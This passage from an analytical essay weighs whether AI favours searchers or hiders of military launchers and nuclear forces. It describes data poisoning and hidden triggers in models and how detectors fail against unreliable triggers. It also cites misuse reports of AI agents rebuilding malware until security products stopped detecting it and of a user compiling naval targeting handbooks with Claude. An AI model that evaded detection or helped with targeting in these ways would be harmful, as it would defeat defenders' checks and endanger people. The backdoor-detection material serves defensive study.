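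Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less tidy evidence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases of graffiti, with informants of varying reliability, and asked whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the method were no more consistent in their judgements than the others. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which users of the method tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. An analyst who made this mistake with the scrapped lorries would count the engine's heat and the radar echo as two separate confirmations.

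Neither experiment involved a deceiver who had planned the evidence. The British analysts were even told to assume that the captive had taken a truth serum. Drawing the grid might still prompt an analyst to consider deception, which the British handlers in the war apparently failed to do. But the tests give little reason to trust the scores, and *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests that the grid may work better with the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns.

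### Checking the origin of data, and hardening the model

When the deceiver has attacked the data itself, the searcher needs to know where each file came from. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point to cryptographic signing as an ordinary defence against data poisoning. A satellite's ground station could sign each picture with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then detect a later change to even one pixel, or a picture that somebody had slipped into the archive. But the signature doesn't show whether the scene was staged. A genuine photograph of a plywood launcher would pass the check, as would a year of genuine photographs of launchers under yellow tarpaulins.

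Another defence is to train a robust model, meaning one that is harder to fool with crafted inputs. Raff and colleagues warn that such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train. They calculate how much accuracy an owner should be willing to give up, leaving aside the cost of training and assuming that every mistake costs the same:

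acceptable loss of accuracy = normal model's accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks

If the normal model is right 95 per cent of the time and 1 per cent of its inputs are attacks, a robust model must be right at least 94.05 per cent of the time to be worth using. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies against using one. A military model may face many more attacks. If they made up 20 per cent of its inputs, a robust model would be worth using at any accuracy above 76 per cent.

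DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to improve such defences through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. Most existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and DARPA wanted defences that would resist whole classes of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists what the programme produced: a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox, a collection of pictures of printed adversarial patterns, and examples of common approaches to building defences. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office.

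Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called the defences "state-of-the-art" but gave no success rate, so GARD's best-documented result is a set of tools for measuring the problem. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) lists resistance to such attacks as one of three research priorities, so the agency evidently does not consider the problem solved.

### Searching a model for hidden triggers

The results of TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, are much better documented. Its researchers looked for hidden triggers in finished models, since a buyer often cannot inspect the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion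 reconstructs an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it takes far more computing.

Some detectors did very well under the conditions they were built for. In one round, four perfectly separated clean language models from poisoned ones whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. This second test was small, and an earlier one with question-answering models had found only a slight drop. Still, a deceiver might deliberately choose an unreliable trigger, because a mark that hid a launcher in only half of the pictures would be useful if it also made the tampering harder to detect.

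Clean models also caused false alarms. A model may accidentally learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake this for sabotage. Even when a detector is right, the owner cannot be sure of removing the trigger without damaging the model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because their mistakes were more independent, which also helps when combining sensors.

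Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs makes the usual detection methods impractical. The searcher can therefore check a small model that recognises launchers more easily than the large one that writes its assessments. For both kinds of model, they recommend checking the data's source and the model's history before use, then filtering its inputs and monitoring its behaviour.

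### The cost of suspicion

An analyst who knows these tricks may start to dismiss true reports. In June 1944 German intelligence saw real preparations for the Soviet attack in Belorussia and classed them as a deception. Believing a false report is the more natural mistake, because people accept information first and reject it only afterwards, according to research cited by Regens and Vandepeer. Doubt therefore takes effort, and institutions have not applied it consistently.

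Godson and Wirtz write in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that American officials sometimes feared deception had shaped their assessments, as in 1976, when the Ford White House had competing teams analyse the intelligence. After the Cold War the worry seemed to fade. According to a history published by the CIA, there were few studies of deception and little expertise in it for 35 years, until the agency's leaders under William Casey, its director in the 1980s, built up the effort to counter it.

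General suspicion does not make reports more accurate. The searcher in the province has a list of about 15 launchers and 10 decoys that passed all three sensors. If its analysts grow wary and throw out half the list without being able to tell which objects are real, they remove about seven launchers and five decoys, and still only 60 per cent of the remaining reports are true. Suspicion helps only when it leads to a test that launchers pass more often than decoys do.

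Deception can therefore help the deceiver even when the other side knows about it. Zhang and colleagues expect that enough false positives could force a military to ignore its AI system altogether, which would benefit the deceiver even if nobody still believed in the decoys. The deceiver may not even need to build any. Suppose the province contains 20 launchers and no decoys, but its government spreads a convincing rumour that there are 80. A searcher who ignored the rumour could rely on the radar and find 18 launchers, while one who believed it would insist on three sensors and find about 15. The rumour would save three launchers at almost no cost. The story that Iran had imported 900,000 inflatable decoys could have had this effect on anyone who believed it, whoever started it.

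The searcher can protect itself by measuring how much deception there is. It could send drones to a random sample of the objects its radar detects and count the decoys. If there were 80 decoys, the chance that the first five objects inspected would all be launchers would be less than 1 per cent, so finding five launchers in a row would be a strong reason to disbelieve the rumour. The drones would have to arrive before the launchers moved, and the searcher would have to repeat the count whenever the hider had enough time to build more decoys.

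## Whether better AI favours the side that searches or the side that hides

Better AI would help a searcher check more decoys in a day, but it would also help a hider design new ones. Senior American officers once expected the searcher to win outright. General Ronald Fogelman, chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted in October 1996 that in the first quarter of the next century it would be possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Five years later Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that American commanders would be able to see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) links this confidence to the 1991 Gulf War, when American sensors and precision weapons helped end the ground fighting within 100 hours.

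The predictions looked wrong at first. NATO struggled to find Serbian armour in Kosovo only three years after Fogelman's forecast. Geist and Blumenthal wrote in *Military Deception* (2019) that two decades of progress in information technology had not delivered such a view of the battlefield, though other writers kept promising it. The quarter-century in Fogelman's forecast ended at the close of 2025, two months before the United States went to war with Iran. In that war, US forces hit some 4,000 targets that appeared after aircraft had taken off, so Fogelman was partly right about vehicles moving in the open. But Owens had promised a view of everything, and about half of Iran's launchers were still intact after five weeks of bombing.

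### Geist's case for the hider

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that such predictions fail for reasons that more computers and sensors cannot remove. One is that some of the data will be wrong, so a searcher needs a theory about which data to distrust. Lin, who reviewed the book, says that theory has to come from outside the data, because any evidence the data offered for it would be open to the same doubts.

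In the province with 20 launchers and 80 decoys, a model that reports 90 per cent of launchers and 30 per cent of decoys produces 42 reports, of which 43 per cent are true. It would also produce 42 reports in a province with 40 launchers and 20 decoys, but there 86 per cent would be true. The analyst can't tell which of these mixes a province has without some idea of how many decoys the hider has built. An informer might know, but the analyst would have to decide whether the informer is honest.

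Geist's argument is weaker when the searcher can send drones to inspect a sample of the reported objects. The analyst would still be assuming that they can tell plywood from steel up close, but that is a much safer assumption than a guess about the hider's plans. The argument matters most for objects that nobody can approach, such as those inside a mountain.

Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Many situations on the ground could explain the same sensor reports. More data rules some of them out, but a program has to check each new item against the rest, and that work can grow faster than anyone can add computers.

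If two satellite pictures taken an hour apart show the same 20 similar trucks, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × … × 1, or about 2.4 billion billion, ways to match the trucks in one picture with those in the other. A standard method finds the best match without trying them all, which would take a computer 77 years at a billion a second, or more than 1,600 years with one more truck. But when a program has to judge whole paths through three or more pictures, no known method is fast in every case.

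Geist and Blumenthal add that AI can produce false signals. They imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that design deceptions to make the other side's data worse. One way to build them would be to train two models against each other, so that one produces fakes, the other tries to spot them, and both improve. This method became known for producing photographs of imaginary people, but they think it could also imitate the signatures of military targets. A hider could train the models on thousands of recordings of its own launchers, while the rival has only a few, perhaps none of them reliable.

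The fakes need not look like anything in particular. Geist and Blumenthal describe a computer-generated picture that resembles a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object, and suggest that a hider could get the same effect by arranging decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment. The hider could also add the flaws typical of fakes to its genuine radio traffic, so that a program looking for fakes rejects it. According to Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, Geist calls the aim "engineered multistability", leaving the rival with several reasonable interpretations and no quick way to choose among them.

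Geist and Blumenthal think poor planning is a major reason deception has not dominated war so far. They quote a description of British planners in the Second World War working like "college students perpetrating a hoax". Software could make the planning more systematic, but it would not make every fake cheap to deliver. A program can cheaply write a thousand hours of false radio messages, and a cheap transmitter can send them. But the hider still needs a heat source to fake a warm engine and metal to fake a radar echo.

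The fog-of-war machine was proposed in 2019, and no army is publicly known to have built a complete one. But *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some American officials already find the information environment "much less transparent" than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse.

### Lin's qualifications, and whether a deceiver can create the hard cases

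Lin admires Geist's book but points out that the results about computation concern the worst case. A problem that would take centuries in the worst case may be quick to solve in the cases commanders meet. Programs can also find approximate answers, sometimes with a guarantee of how far they can fall short of the best one. Suppose the shortest route for a drone inspecting 42 objects takes six hours. A program that guarantees a route no more than twice as long will find one that takes at most 12, which is more useful today than a perfect route that takes a century to compute. Lin warns that this depends on designers understanding the problem, because the guarantee no longer holds if their simplifying assumptions are wrong.

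Approximate answers are less useful when the task is to locate something. A program might score two explanations of the same pictures at 98 and 97 out of 100, with one placing the launcher in the northern wood and the other in the southern. Although the scores are close, a missile fired on the basis of the lower-scoring explanation may hit an empty wood. Geist and Blumenthal similarly suggested in 2019 that a deceiver could exploit the mistakes that approximate methods are bound to make.

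A hider could try to produce the hard cases on purpose by using many similar vehicles. Suppose 100 of them are spread over a province 100 kilometres long and 100 wide, and none can travel faster than 50 kilometres an hour. If a satellite takes a picture every four hours, a vehicle in one picture could be almost any of the 100 in the next. If it takes one every 24 minutes, a vehicle can move at most 20 kilometres between pictures, and only about a dozen others could be confused with it. If it takes one every five minutes, there will usually be no other vehicle close enough to confuse with it. In this case more data makes the matching easier, contrary to Geist's general rule.

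The hider can respond by bringing all 100 vehicles into one large depot overnight. The next morning, each vehicle that drives out could be any of those that drove in. The pictures don't show which one it is, so the searcher can't find out by using a faster computer, however fast it is. The hider therefore doesn't need to give the searcher a problem that is hard in the complexity-theory sense.

Forcing the rival's program into a truly hard calculation looks much more difficult. The hider would have to know how the program discards unlikely matches, then steer dozens of vehicles so that it discards the correct match, despite breakdowns and traffic. Geist and Blumenthal offer some indirect support for the idea, reporting that the tracking systems of 2019 worked fairly well in quiet, uncluttered conditions but got rapidly worse in difficult ones. That suggests a hider could make tracking much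 less reliable with plain clutter, at least against systems of that age. There is no public record of anyone deliberately creating a worst case for a working military system.

Creating ambiguity at the depot also puts the whole force at risk, because for one night it is all in one place that the searcher can see, and a single raid could destroy it. Smaller groups are safer but leave the searcher fewer possibilities to tell apart. A hider can therefore create great uncertainty at chosen times and places, but probably not across a whole country for months.

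### The case for the searcher

The searcher can learn from each trick it discovers. RAND's simulated radar model, for example, recovered nearly all its accuracy after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. The searcher can also use what it learns to re-examine old pictures. If analysts learn in October that launchers have been hiding under haystacks, a model can search a year of old pictures for similar stacks and find barns and woods that the crews may use again. Human analysts would rarely have time to do this.

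How much AI helps the searcher depends on how fast each side adapts. Suppose a hider introduces a new kind of decoy every 30 days, and each kind works for 20 days before the searcher learns to recognise it. The hider then has a working decoy two-thirds of the time. If AI helps the searcher learn in five days, that share falls to one-sixth. If the hider also uses AI, and produces a new kind of decoy every ten days, it rises to half.

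The searcher probably has the edge when decoys are physical, because it can distribute a software update within hours, whereas the hider has to build each new design and move it into place. When the decoys are software, the hider can be just as quick. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian cyber-espionage group whose AI agents checked whether known security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now change their tools faster than defenders can write new detections. But this group knew which security products it had to evade, whereas a missile crew has no copy of the American military's software to test its decoys against.

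AI also eases the shortage of analysts. If AI looks for the trucks, an analyst can instead check whether the trucks it finds are real. That should help against decoys, although commanders may prefer to use the time saved to strike more targets.

A lead in AI could improve the sensors too. Engineers might use AI to design lighter radar satellites, recover fainter echoes from existing ones, or build drones that stay up longer. They might also find a new kind of sensor, and a hider cannot prepare for one it has never heard of. A net that blocks heat at the wavelengths today's cameras detect may not block it at others. This argument is speculative, and better design is unlikely to let a satellite see a launcher through hundreds of metres of rock.

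### A game of hiding places and looks

Mathematicians study this contest as a search game. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) analyses a version in which a hider chooses one of several boxes and a searcher searches them one at a time. Searching a box takes time *t*, and a search of the right box succeeds with probability *q*, so the searcher may have to search the same box again. The searcher wants to find the hider quickly, while the hider wants to prolong the search.

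If the searcher knows the probability *p* that the hider is in each box, its best next move is to open the box with the highest value of

p × q ÷ t

This is the chance of success per unit of time. After each failed search, *p* falls for that box and rises for the others. The hider can make all the boxes equally unattractive at the start by choosing each one with a probability proportional to *t* ÷ *q*. It should therefore favour places that are slow to search and easy to overlook, but not use only those.

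Suppose a launcher can hide in a field, an orchard or a forest, and a drone takes an hour to search any of them. A search always finds a launcher hidden in the field, but finds one in the orchard only half the time and one in the forest a quarter of the time. The values of *t* ÷ *q* are then 1, 2 and 4, so the crew should choose by lot, with a chance of 1/7 for the field, 2/7 for the orchard and 4/7 for the forest. The table assumes that the drone's operators know the crew's rule but not the result of the draw.

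| How the crew chooses | Chance that the best first look finds it | Average time until the drone finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Always the forest | 25% | 4.0 hours |
| Each place equally often | 33% | 4.4 hours |
| Field 1/7, orchard 2/7, forest 4/7 | 14% | 5.7 hours |

A crew that always picks the best cover is found soonest on average, because the drone spends every hour searching there. A crew may be able to do even better than 5.7 hours. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) notes that the rule behind that figure is the best one only in special cases and that the general game is still unsolved.

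The searcher should randomise as well. If the drone has time for only one look before the launcher moves, its operators should also choose the field one time in seven, the orchard two times in seven and the forest four times in seven. The drone then has a one in seven chance of success wherever the crew has gone. If it always searched the forest, a crew that noticed could park safely in the field.

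Better recognition helps the searcher only up to a limit. With a perfect model, the single look would succeed a third of the time instead of a seventh, but no more often, because it still covers only one of the three places. If a searcher with a perfect model can check *k* of *N* equally good hiding places before the launcher moves, the chance of finding it is *k* ÷ *N*. With 30 places and three looks, the chance is 10 per cent. To raise it, the searcher needs more drones or has to stop the launcher moving so often.

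The searching side can also try to reduce *N* by predicting where the crew will go, and AI may be very good at this if the crew has habits. Most people do, even when they try to act at random. The crew can avoid this by drawing lots, but it still has to choose from places with a usable road and enough fuel within reach.

A crew that can see the drone can also move in response to its route. *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026) finds that a hider who observes the beginning of the searcher's route may gain by moving, because what it has seen rules out some of the searcher's possible routes. Suppose a drone with a perfect model visits the field, orchard and forest once each in random order. It is sure to find a crew that stays put, but if the crew can slip unseen into the place the drone has just left, the drone finds it only by searching its hiding place first,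 which happens a third of the time. The operators can counter this by sometimes sending the drone back to a place it has already searched.

A state with many launchers has to randomise the whole arrangement, including how many launchers share a hiding place. *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017) examines a game in which several hidden objects can share a box, and shows how the hider can randomise arrangements so that every search plan takes the same effort on average. If a state always put exactly one launcher in each wood, a drone could leave a wood after finding one, but if some woods have two, it has to keep looking.

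### What a weaker state can test, borrow and buy

A weaker state knows its own launchers, roads and barns far better than its rival does. Lin considers this an advantage because the hider can simulate an attack and test countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. Geist expects AI to be most useful for this work. But the simulation's accuracy depends on how well the hider models the searcher. A launcher crew can measure how warm its engine looks through a camouflage net, but it cannot find out whether the rival's software would detect it.

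The hider can use other models as stand-ins for the rival's. If the rival's military relies on a commercial model, the hider might buy access to a similar one and show it photographs of decoys. A decoy that fools several unrelated models seems more likely to fool a secret one. But Shrestha and colleagues' printed pattern worked well on only some of the models they had not attacked directly, which is a reason not to rely on this method. Even with a good stand-in for the camera model, the hider learns nothing about the rival's radar. A state that cannot test its tricks has good reason to prefer tunnels, roofs and random movement, whose value depends much less on the details of the rival's software.

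Weaker states can use commercial AI for searching too. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude collect and analyse public information to recommend targets among US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built a program to identify and track ships. The user also compiled "targeting handbooks" from material that included the names of American personnel from the captions of public military photographs, the identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, scripts for requesting commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements.

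Bresnick and Probasco refer to this report when they write that Iran reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases. But Anthropic's account concerns naval forces, not bases. Schuler (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data* that the company did not identify the user or say which ships or areas were involved. Anthropic also gives no evidence that the handbooks led to an attack.

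Iran repeatedly hit American bases. Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) carries an Associated Press investigation that used satellite pictures to count more than 115 strikes on 26 sites. Iran had little need for AI to find these sites, because they do not move. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, found detailed and potentially sensitive information about the bases on public mapping sites. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Iran also obtained satellite pictures from Chinese sources before a strike that killed three American servicemen.

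Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* cites an Australian report that Iran may have used images on which the Chinese company MizarVision had used AI to mark military sites. But the security firm found no independent confirmation that Iran used AI on the battlefield, and it attributes Iran's main military successes to older methods such as mass drone and missile attacks.

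The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update September 9 2026* reports that Iran was struggling to pinpoint moving commercial ships and sometimes struck stationary ones instead. The institute's *Iran Update September 1 2026* describes American strikes on radars and other equipment that Iran apparently used to locate ships. A language model can't replace those radars. It can organise public data about a fleet, but that data may be hours old.

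A state that asks a rival's commercial model where to hide its launchers might be telling its enemy. Anthropic could see what the Iran-linked user was doing, banned the account and shared intelligence about it with government authorities. A state can avoid this risk by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, on its own computers. The same report describes a consultant who used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it working.

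### When each side gains

In the Iran war, each side both searched and hid. The United States had far better AI and sensors, but many Iranian launchers survived. Iran had little confirmed battlefield AI, but it found and hit 26 American sites. The comparison isn't a clean test, since many of the launchers survived in tunnels whose positions the Americans knew. Still, the type of target seems to have mattered more than whose AI was better. A large radar on a concrete base can't be moved to a randomly chosen position, and the US eventually moved aircraft and other equipment out of the Gulf.

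Better AI helps searchers most when they already have more pictures than their analysts can examine, as at the Indian test site in 1998. It also helps when a target has to keep working and leaves traces, because a model can connect a fuel delivery on Monday with tyre tracks on Thursday. Searchers need a way to confirm what they find, such as a drone that can fly low over a suspicious barn, or they risk training their model on the hider's fakes. Control of the air therefore helps them both look more often and check what they find.

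The hider gains when it has many hiding places and needs to leave them only briefly. Forests, cities and tunnels with several exits increase the number of places a drone must check. AI helps the hider further if it is used to vary movements, test decoys against models that stand in for the rival's, and fill the radio spectrum with plausible false traffic. AI helps less in a desert with one road, or when the hider has bulky equipment that can only be imitated with heat and metal. The hider must also keep examples of its tricks out of the rival's hands, which becomes harder the longer a war lasts.

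Equal progress in AI would therefore not benefit both sides equally. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) contrasts Geist's view with the fear that a future superintelligent AI could make a disarming strike possible. It argues that no single answer covers every use of AI. One condition it names is the reliability of the algorithms and their data, which a competent hider will try to undermine.

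The outcome also depends on what the searcher is trying to achieve. The hunt for Iraq's Scuds slowed the launches without a confirmed kill of a single mobile launcher. A searcher that only wants to slow the firing can succeed even if it misses most of the launchers. But a searcher that must destroy every launcher before any can fire, as in a first strike on a nuclear force, needs almost all these conditions in its favour at once.

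## Hidden nuclear forces under AI-enabled surveillance

To disarm a rival, a nuclear power must destroy almost all of the rival's second-strike force, the weapons meant to survive an attack and retaliate. The United States could tolerate missing many of Iran's launchers in 2026, but if even a twentieth of a nuclear force survived, the attacker might lose several cities within the hour.

### Finding every launcher at once

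Suppose the rival has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of locating each one at the moment of the strike. If those chances are independent, five launchers escape on average. The chance that none escapes is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of finding all 100, the attacker would need to locate each one with a probability of 99.3 per cent. It must then hit them as well. If it destroys only 95 per cent of the launchers it locates, about ten survive instead of five.

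A small force is much easier to disarm. An attacker with the same 95 per cent chance of finding each launcher has a 60 per cent chance of finding all ten.

In practice, the chances of finding each launcher are not independent, because launcher crews share codes, training and equipment. The attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding any given launcher in every row of this table, but the results differ greatly.

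| What decides whether the attacker finds a launcher | Average number that escape | Chance that none escapes | Chance that ten or more escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate luck for each launcher | 5 | 0.6% | 3% |
| One broken code, which reveals all 100 positions 95% of the time and none otherwise | 5 | 95% | 5% |
| One trick, which hides 50 launchers 10% of the time and none otherwise | 5 | 90% | 10% |
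| 95 drones, each following a different launcher | 5 | 0% | 0% |

An attack that would almost certainly fail will usually succeed if the attacker has broken the defender's code, but when it does fail, all 100 launchers survive. A defender that discovers the break can cause that failure by continuing to use the code and reporting false positions. With 95 drones, the attacker instead knows that exactly five launchers will escape. An attacker that has tested its sensors on one launcher at a time cannot tell which row applies.

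### Cold War tracking of submarines and missiles

Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence was much better at finding submarines and mobile missiles than most experts believed. Those experts have assumed that such forces are too hard to find for a disarming strike to work.

Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s had short-range missiles, so they had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with a network of microphones on the seabed. In deep water, sound bends back towards a middle layer where it travels most slowly, and it can stay there for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a rough position, and an American submarine then followed the Soviet one, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they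 were following.

Soviet engineers then built longer-range missiles, which let the submarines stay near home, where the Soviet fleet protected them and the water was too shallow for the microphones to hear them from far away. A spy ring inside the US Navy was also keeping Moscow informed. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000) dates the American "happy time" to 1960–80 and calls the next decade "acoustic parity".

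The Americans responded by towing long lines of microphones closer to Soviet waters and, reportedly, by tapping Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s and later reviewed the Pokhran failure for the CIA, recalled that the Navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". Since this was the period of parity, his confidence may have come as much from the taps as from the microphones.

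There is less evidence about mobile missiles. In 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the truck-mounted SS-25, President Reagan ordered urgent work on a way to attack such weapons. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50–75 per cent of them. Meeting that goal could still have left 25–50 per cent of the launchers, so the aim was to limit the damage from retaliation rather than to prevent retaliation altogether.

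The main method was listening to radio traffic. A mobile missile usually travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, any of which may use the radio. Satellites alone could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. But if the listeners had broken the code, they could hear a crew report its arrival at "Location XYZ" and gradually work out which clearing that was.

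How well this worked is still secret. The NSA history has two pages on the subject, both entirely blacked out. A Russian officer, citing the Western press, wrote that the Americans had located rail-mobile SS-24 missiles by their radio signals. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises the research but expects critics to object to how often Long and Green use words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The objection is much stronger for the missiles than for the submarines, where the evidence includes collisions and an admiral's testimony.

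Long and Green also explain why the failed hunt for Iraq's Scuds in 1991 is a poor guide to a nuclear war. The Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand. Scud crews took their orders by land line and courier, which gave the Americans little to intercept, but those channels would be dangerously slow for a nuclear state. A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, which makes it easier to move and hide.

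An attacker can also use nuclear weapons to compensate for not knowing a launcher's exact position, but only if they arrive quickly. Suppose a warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, and a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction. If the warheads arrive 10 minutes after the last sighting, the attacker needs at least three to cover every place the launcher could be. After 30 minutes it needs at least 25, or 2,500 for 100 launchers. Roads reduce these numbers, because a vehicle of more than 100 tons cannot drive everywhere. But in 1988 the US Air Force expected that, even with faster procedures, it would need almost 12 minutes to retarget ten missiles before launching any of them.

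### Predictions that concealment will fail

Long and Green built on the work of the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who had argued that accurate missiles could now destroy even heavily protected silos. Lieber and Press concluded that an American first strike on Russia or China would very probably succeed, partly because those countries kept their forces at low readiness. In an online essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale objects that their 2006 paper relied on several optimistic assumptions. In a 2017 paper, Lieber and Press argued that better sensors, data analysis and underwater drones would favour those hunting submarines, but Pimpale notes that they did not examine these technologies in depth.

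In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects the improvement to come from combining many sources, none decisive alone. Drones, hacked computers, security cameras, tracked phones and informers would each occasionally detect a launcher, and AI would decide where to look next. In the Cold War, satellites passed only occasionally and agents seldom reported. Bracken particularly emphasizes insiders, because a disloyal computer technician could reveal or disable a whole missile force, which would have the same effect on the calculation as a broken code.

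In *The Standstill Conundrum*, the former American arms negotiator Gottemoeller (2021) predicts that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France will all lose the ability to hide their nuclear forces at about the same time, in 20 to 25 years. She calls the result "transparency parity". Every weapon would be a target, so all of them would have to stand on high alert, as land-based missiles do now. She allows that this might be stable, because no country would gain an advantage by building more missiles that the others could immediately target.

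This prediction assumes that the five states keep pace with one another in sensors and AI. The forecast for submarines is also tentative. Gottemoeller had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but began to wonder because of progress in quantum sensors, which can detect very faint signals.

### If one side's costs fell tenfold

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) considers what happens if one state pulls far ahead in AI instead. Its engineers could use AI for most of the design, testing and paperwork behind satellites, missiles and interceptors. Pimpale thinks this could cut the leader's costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, while its rivals' costs stayed the same. On this view, the high cost of such systems has protected nuclear forces more than physical limits have.

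Cheap interceptors would matter as much as cheap sensors, because an attacker that can shoot down the surviving missiles does not have to find every launcher. The United States now has 44 interceptors to defend the whole country, each with an estimated 55 per cent chance of success. If five launchers escaped and fired three warheads each, an average of one or two warheads would get through this defence, assuming that the interceptor shots are independent and there are no decoys.

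In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which gives the missile builder a cost-exchange ratio of 10 to 1. Pimpale reverses the ratio by assuming that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only match the price of the missile. If each shot still had a 55 per cent chance of success, the defender would then need four interceptors to be at least 95 per cent sure of stopping one warhead, and would spend $4 million to counter a $1 million missile. Reversing the ratio therefore requires either a much larger fall in price or much better interceptors. The longer essay assumes both, with the price of a ground-based interceptor falling from about $70 million to $3 million and each interceptor carrying many kill vehicles.

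Pimpale's evidence on manufacturing also does not support a tenfold fall in costs. It comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21–22 per cent on administration and sales, and 31–51 per cent mostly on building and launching. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, building and launching would also have to become 68–80 per cent cheaper.

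Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. The argument is reasonable for specialised parts made in small numbers, but mass production depends on skills that factory workers have never written down, and Pimpale calls this the biggest uncertainty in the plan.

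### Submarines at sea

The oceans are a harder problem for the attacker than the factories. If a rival has five missile submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all five is 77 per cent, far better than for 100 launchers. But by Pimpale's figures, one missed submarine could carry up to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads each, or up to 160 warheads in all.

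Pimpale proposes using radar satellites to find submarines by their surface wakes. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that this can work. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if it were already pointed at the right spot, but would probably miss in a wide search. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, makes no detectable waves. A missile submarine has little reason to go faster or shallower, so the method would mostly detect submarines whose crews were careless.

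Satellites could also use lasers, which Pimpale says can detect a submarine down to about 200 metres, but cloud and sea ice block them. Underwater drones could follow a submarine once somebody had found it. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that such drones must be quiet, long-lasting and able to report through water, and that their small size limits their power. Better software does not remove those limits, although AI might help engineers design better batteries and sensors.

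In the longer essay, Pimpale concedes that no single detection method is enough and that no country can now find all of another's submarines. Pimpale still estimates that a state with a large AI lead could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years. A new class of submarine would take at least five to seven years, so the hiding state could not redesign its fleet in time, but it could much sooner change where and how its submarines sail.

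### Tunnels, decoys and untested software

On land, the rival can hide its forces faster than the leader can prepare an attack. Pimpale accepts that within weeks or months a state could cover remote roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar, lay cloth on top to block cameras, and add decoy launchers. The satellites and interceptors needed for an attack would take years to build, and Pimpale acknowledges that nobody could disguise a large field of interceptors. The rival would therefore have a long warning, though a shorter one if the leader had hidden its new sensors on ordinary communications satellites.

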